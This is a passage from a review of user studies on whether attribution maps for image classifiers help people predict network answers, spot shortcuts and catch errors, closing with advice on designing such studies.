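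The maps came from the alpha-beta rule with weights of 2 and −1. Sixt and colleagues found that the upper layers of VGG-16 have little influence on maps made with this rule, so participants may have learned more about the outlines of horses than about what the network's predictions were based on. The study had no group that saw the output of an edge detector, which would have helped to settle this.

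Alqaraawi and colleagues had also tried LIME, which marks whole patches of an image. They chose LRP partly because most participants in a pilot study preferred its maps, which follow the contours of objects. The maps' appearance therefore influenced the choice of method, even though the study measured performance.

### Picture or caption?

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced TCAV, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people can tell from maps if a network relies on a picture or its caption. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. In one training set the caption always matched the picture, and in others a random word replaced it some or all of the time. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the picture.

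Fifty online workers each completed six tasks about one of two networks. In each task they saw four images with their maps and rated, from 1 to 10, how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings correctly identified which was more important 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Workers were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. For images of cabs, one network relied mainly on the picture, but workers thought the caption mattered more.

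The maps came from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, not LRP. Whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so comparing them would not have helped. The researchers knew roughly what each network relied on, so they could rule out an odd network as the only reason the maps looked odd. They could not tell whether the maps were wrong or the workers had misread them.

### Projecting one's own beliefs

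People tend to expect a network to give the answer they would give. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, call this belief projection. They showed participants a photograph and two labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and asked which one a ResNet-50 had chosen. The network was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. Someone who always knew the correct label and expected the network to choose it would predict all of its correct answers and none of its errors, an accuracy of 33%.

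Bayesian teaching is a way of choosing explanations by modelling the person who will receive them. Here it selected example images that should lead a simulated learner to the network's answer. The same principle produced the maps, which turn out to be equivalent to those of RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and observes the output. Participants predicted the following shares of the network's answers:

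| Photographs | No explanation | Maps and selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Network wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without an explanation, participants behaved much as if they assumed the network would answer as they would. The more familiar the categories were, the better participants predicted the network's correct answers and the worse they predicted its errors.

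The explanations raised the total by five points only because the network was wrong so often. Participants gained 11.4 points on its errors and lost 6.4 points on its correct answers. If these gains and losses held for other networks, explanations would lower the total for any network that is wrong less than about 36% of the time, and by 2.8 points for one that is wrong 20% of the time.

The effect seems to be partly that explanations made participants doubt the network more in general. They expected it to be right less often, both when it was right (79% with explanations, 85% without) and when it was wrong (56% with, 67% without). The gap between these two rates, which measures how well participants told the cases apart, grew only from 18 to 23 points. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared all the groups with maps to all those without. The groups with maps predicted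 the network's errors better and its correct answers worse. Well-chosen examples instead helped people predict the correct answers.

### When maps help

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps. Of the 47 that compared maps with no maps, 55% reported a benefit, 30% reported harm and 70% reported no effect. The figures overlap because one study can have several results, and they don't reflect the size of the effects. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of performance.

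Whether maps helped people depended more on the task than on the attribution method. Maps helped most consistently when people had to find out that a network relied on a shortcut. They rarely helped people classify images of everyday objects, medical images or sonar images of mines themselves, and several apparent successes came from comparing maps with guessing. However, people who received maps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories did better in a later test.

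Müller found that maps helped with tasks about the network mostly when the network was wrong, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and with tasks about the image only when the network was right. In one medical study, maps improved diagnoses when the disease was present but also led doctors to diagnose it in healthy patients.

Three experiments by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, illustrate how much depends on the task. In each round, participants studied five images together with the network's answers and, in most groups, maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. After three rounds, the researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of a group that had never seen maps, so a score above 1 means that the maps helped:

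| Map | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Eye-catching regions, no network involved | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky and wolf network relied on backgrounds such as snow or grass. Grad-CAM raised average accuracy on this task from about 62% to 82%. The plain gradient was among the best methods for the leaves, although it had been among the worst for the huskies. Gradient times input, which gives the same map as LRP-0 in a ReLU network, was never significantly better than no map.

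No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the maps for both species mark the ears, a viewer still doesn't know which ear shape leads to which answer. In line with this, maps were less useful when the marked regions looked more alike for the two classes.

### Spotting wrong answers

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence high. Others saw the three most similar training images of the predicted class, and another group saw a heatmap from a program that finds the most prominent object in a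 picture without using the classifier.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people who saw only the classifier's label and confidence correctly judged whether the label was right 84.8% of the time. All three kinds of heatmap raised this by roughly two to four percentage points. One of them was unrelated to the classifier, so the improvement does not have to come from insight into the network. Nguyen and colleagues report that people shown the unrelated heatmap rejected labels more often, which made them better at catching errors.

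In a harder mix of photographs, two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the image to mislead the network. Average accuracy was:

| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
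| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Showing people similar images helped them most on ImageNet, but both this method and extremal perturbation made them significantly worse at judging dog breeds. Few lay people can check a breed themselves, and a map that highlights a dog fits the label "Gordon setter" whatever the dog's breed.

Kim, Meister and colleagues found the same readiness to agree in *HIVE*, a set of 19 small studies with 950 participants. When people saw a bird photograph with one prediction and its Grad-CAM map, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. In another task, people saw maps for four unnamed species and picked the correct species 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing.

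However, when participants were asked which species the network had chosen, they answered correctly 53.6% of the time even when the network was wrong. The maps contained information about the network's choice, but participants could not use them to see that the choice was wrong. A perfectly faithful map could have the same result, since it is meant to show what led to the network's answer.

Participants still valued the explanations. To switch to a model without them, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. This preference could lead people to accept more errors in exchange for maps that do little to reveal them.

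### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

Localisation scores are a poor guide to how much a map helps. Nguyen and colleagues compared them with users' accuracy on individual photographs. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.22 for intersection over union, so each score accounts for less than 5% of the variation in accuracy. With extremal perturbation or dog breeds, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. The network had classified all the photographs correctly, so these results do not show how the scores relate to spotting errors. Kim, Meister and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between localisation scores and participants' confidence in the prediction.

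Deletion scores were no better at predicting how useful a method was to people in Colin and colleagues' experiments. Some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful in the husky and leaf tasks. With only six methods per task, the apparent negative relationship is uncertain, but the experiments showed no sign of the positive relationship that developers usually assume.

Müller concludes that both kinds of score typically diverge from how well users perform. In several reviewed studies, even badly distorted maps did little harm to performance. For instance, people estimated ages from faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. In another study, well-placed maps made people agree with the network whether it was right or wrong.

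Deletion tests could still be good measures of faithfulness despite these results, because a map can mark exactly the pixels that the network depends on without helping people tell two foxes apart.

### Studies since 2025

The experiments described so far used older networks, mostly ResNets and VGG-16, and more recent studies are no more conclusive. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), participants checked whether software had aligned medical images correctly. They were right 55% of the time on their own, 71% with an AI system's verdict, and 68% with the verdict and an explanation. Yet they rated the version with explanations higher for trust and helpfulness.

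*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Experts given explanations in terms of named concepts reached 75% accuracy, and those also shown attribution maps reached 81.7%. The difference could easily be due to chance (one-tailed p = 0.09).

Other recent studies do not measure how well people understand the model. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the network. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people had to name an object from a heatmap and the part of the image it left visible. The comparison was fair because all the methods revealed equally large areas, but maps score well on this test if they show a recognisable object. A map that correctly marked the copyright tag in a horse photograph would fail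 because people could not name the horse from the tag.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses a more informative task. Its 200 participants saw images with at least two objects and had to pick the object that each map was meant to explain. A rule like z-plus, which can produce nearly the same map for a cat and a dog, should do badly on this task. But as with the class comparison, success would not show that the maps mark the right evidence.

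### Designing a study

Researchers first need to decide what the maps are for. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs to predict the network's errors, while a doctor needs to make better diagnoses. Müller advises choosing tasks in which knowing where to look could plausibly help. Whatever the task, asking participants for a choice with a correct answer is better than asking for a rating. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for its detailed ratings, because people differ greatly in how they score vague concepts.

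The comparison groups determine what a positive result means:

| Group | Why include it |
|---|---|
| No map | Shows how much people can predict from the images and answers alone |
| Relevance map | The method under test |
| Edge detector, or a map from a network with random weights | Shows whether any plausible heatmap would help as much |
| Similar training images | Shows whether a simpler explanation does better |

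Each participant should belong to only one group, as in Colin and colleagues' experiments, because people who see the same images first without maps and then with them may improve through practice.

If a study tests whether maps help people understand a model, participants should see maps while learning but not during the test, when a map could give away the model's answer. For example, a method that coloured every image the model labels "cat" red and every image it labels "dog" blue would let participants predict the labels perfectly without explaining anything. If people will see maps when they use the model, a second test should include maps, preferably without class names.

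The test should include images the network gets right and images it gets wrong, and the researcher should report results for the two groups separately. To estimate the maps' effect in practice, the researcher can weight these results by the network's real error rate. Before collecting data, it is also worth calculating how simple strategies would score, such as always answering "yes" or always expecting the network to be right.

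Many studies are too small for the effects they look for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s²/d²

participants, where s is the standard deviation of individual scores. In the LRP study, s was about 11 percentage points and d was 5.6, which gives 61 people per group. The study had 32 with maps and 32 without, so an effect of that size had only about an even chance of reaching significance. More test images per person would reduce s, and would also make the result depend less on the particular photographs.

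Using language models in place of human participants is cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can predict the answers from prior knowledge of the task, without using the explanation. Hiding the class names makes this harder, although the models can then score well with explanations that do little more than reveal the label.

### A helpful map need not be faithful

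Even a well-designed study of this kind measures how useful a map is, and a map can be useful without being faithful, or the reverse. As with the foxes, a faithful map may leave people no better at predicting the network. It may also fail to help because it is too detailed to follow or because people have not had enough practice with it.

Conversely, an unfaithful map can help people predict a model's answers. Suppose a network sorts leaves into two families almost perfectly by their veins, but the maps wrongly mark the edges. If the edges also differ between the families, participants can learn to tell the leaves apart by their edges. They will then predict the network's answers well, because it is nearly always right, even though they have the wrong idea of how it works.

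Participants were less likely to succeed this way in the husky and wolf experiment. Half of the answers they saw were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help them predict the network's output. To do well, they had to notice that the network was responding to the background. Grad-CAM's success in this experiment is therefore better evidence that its maps reflected the network than equal success in the leaf experiment would have been.
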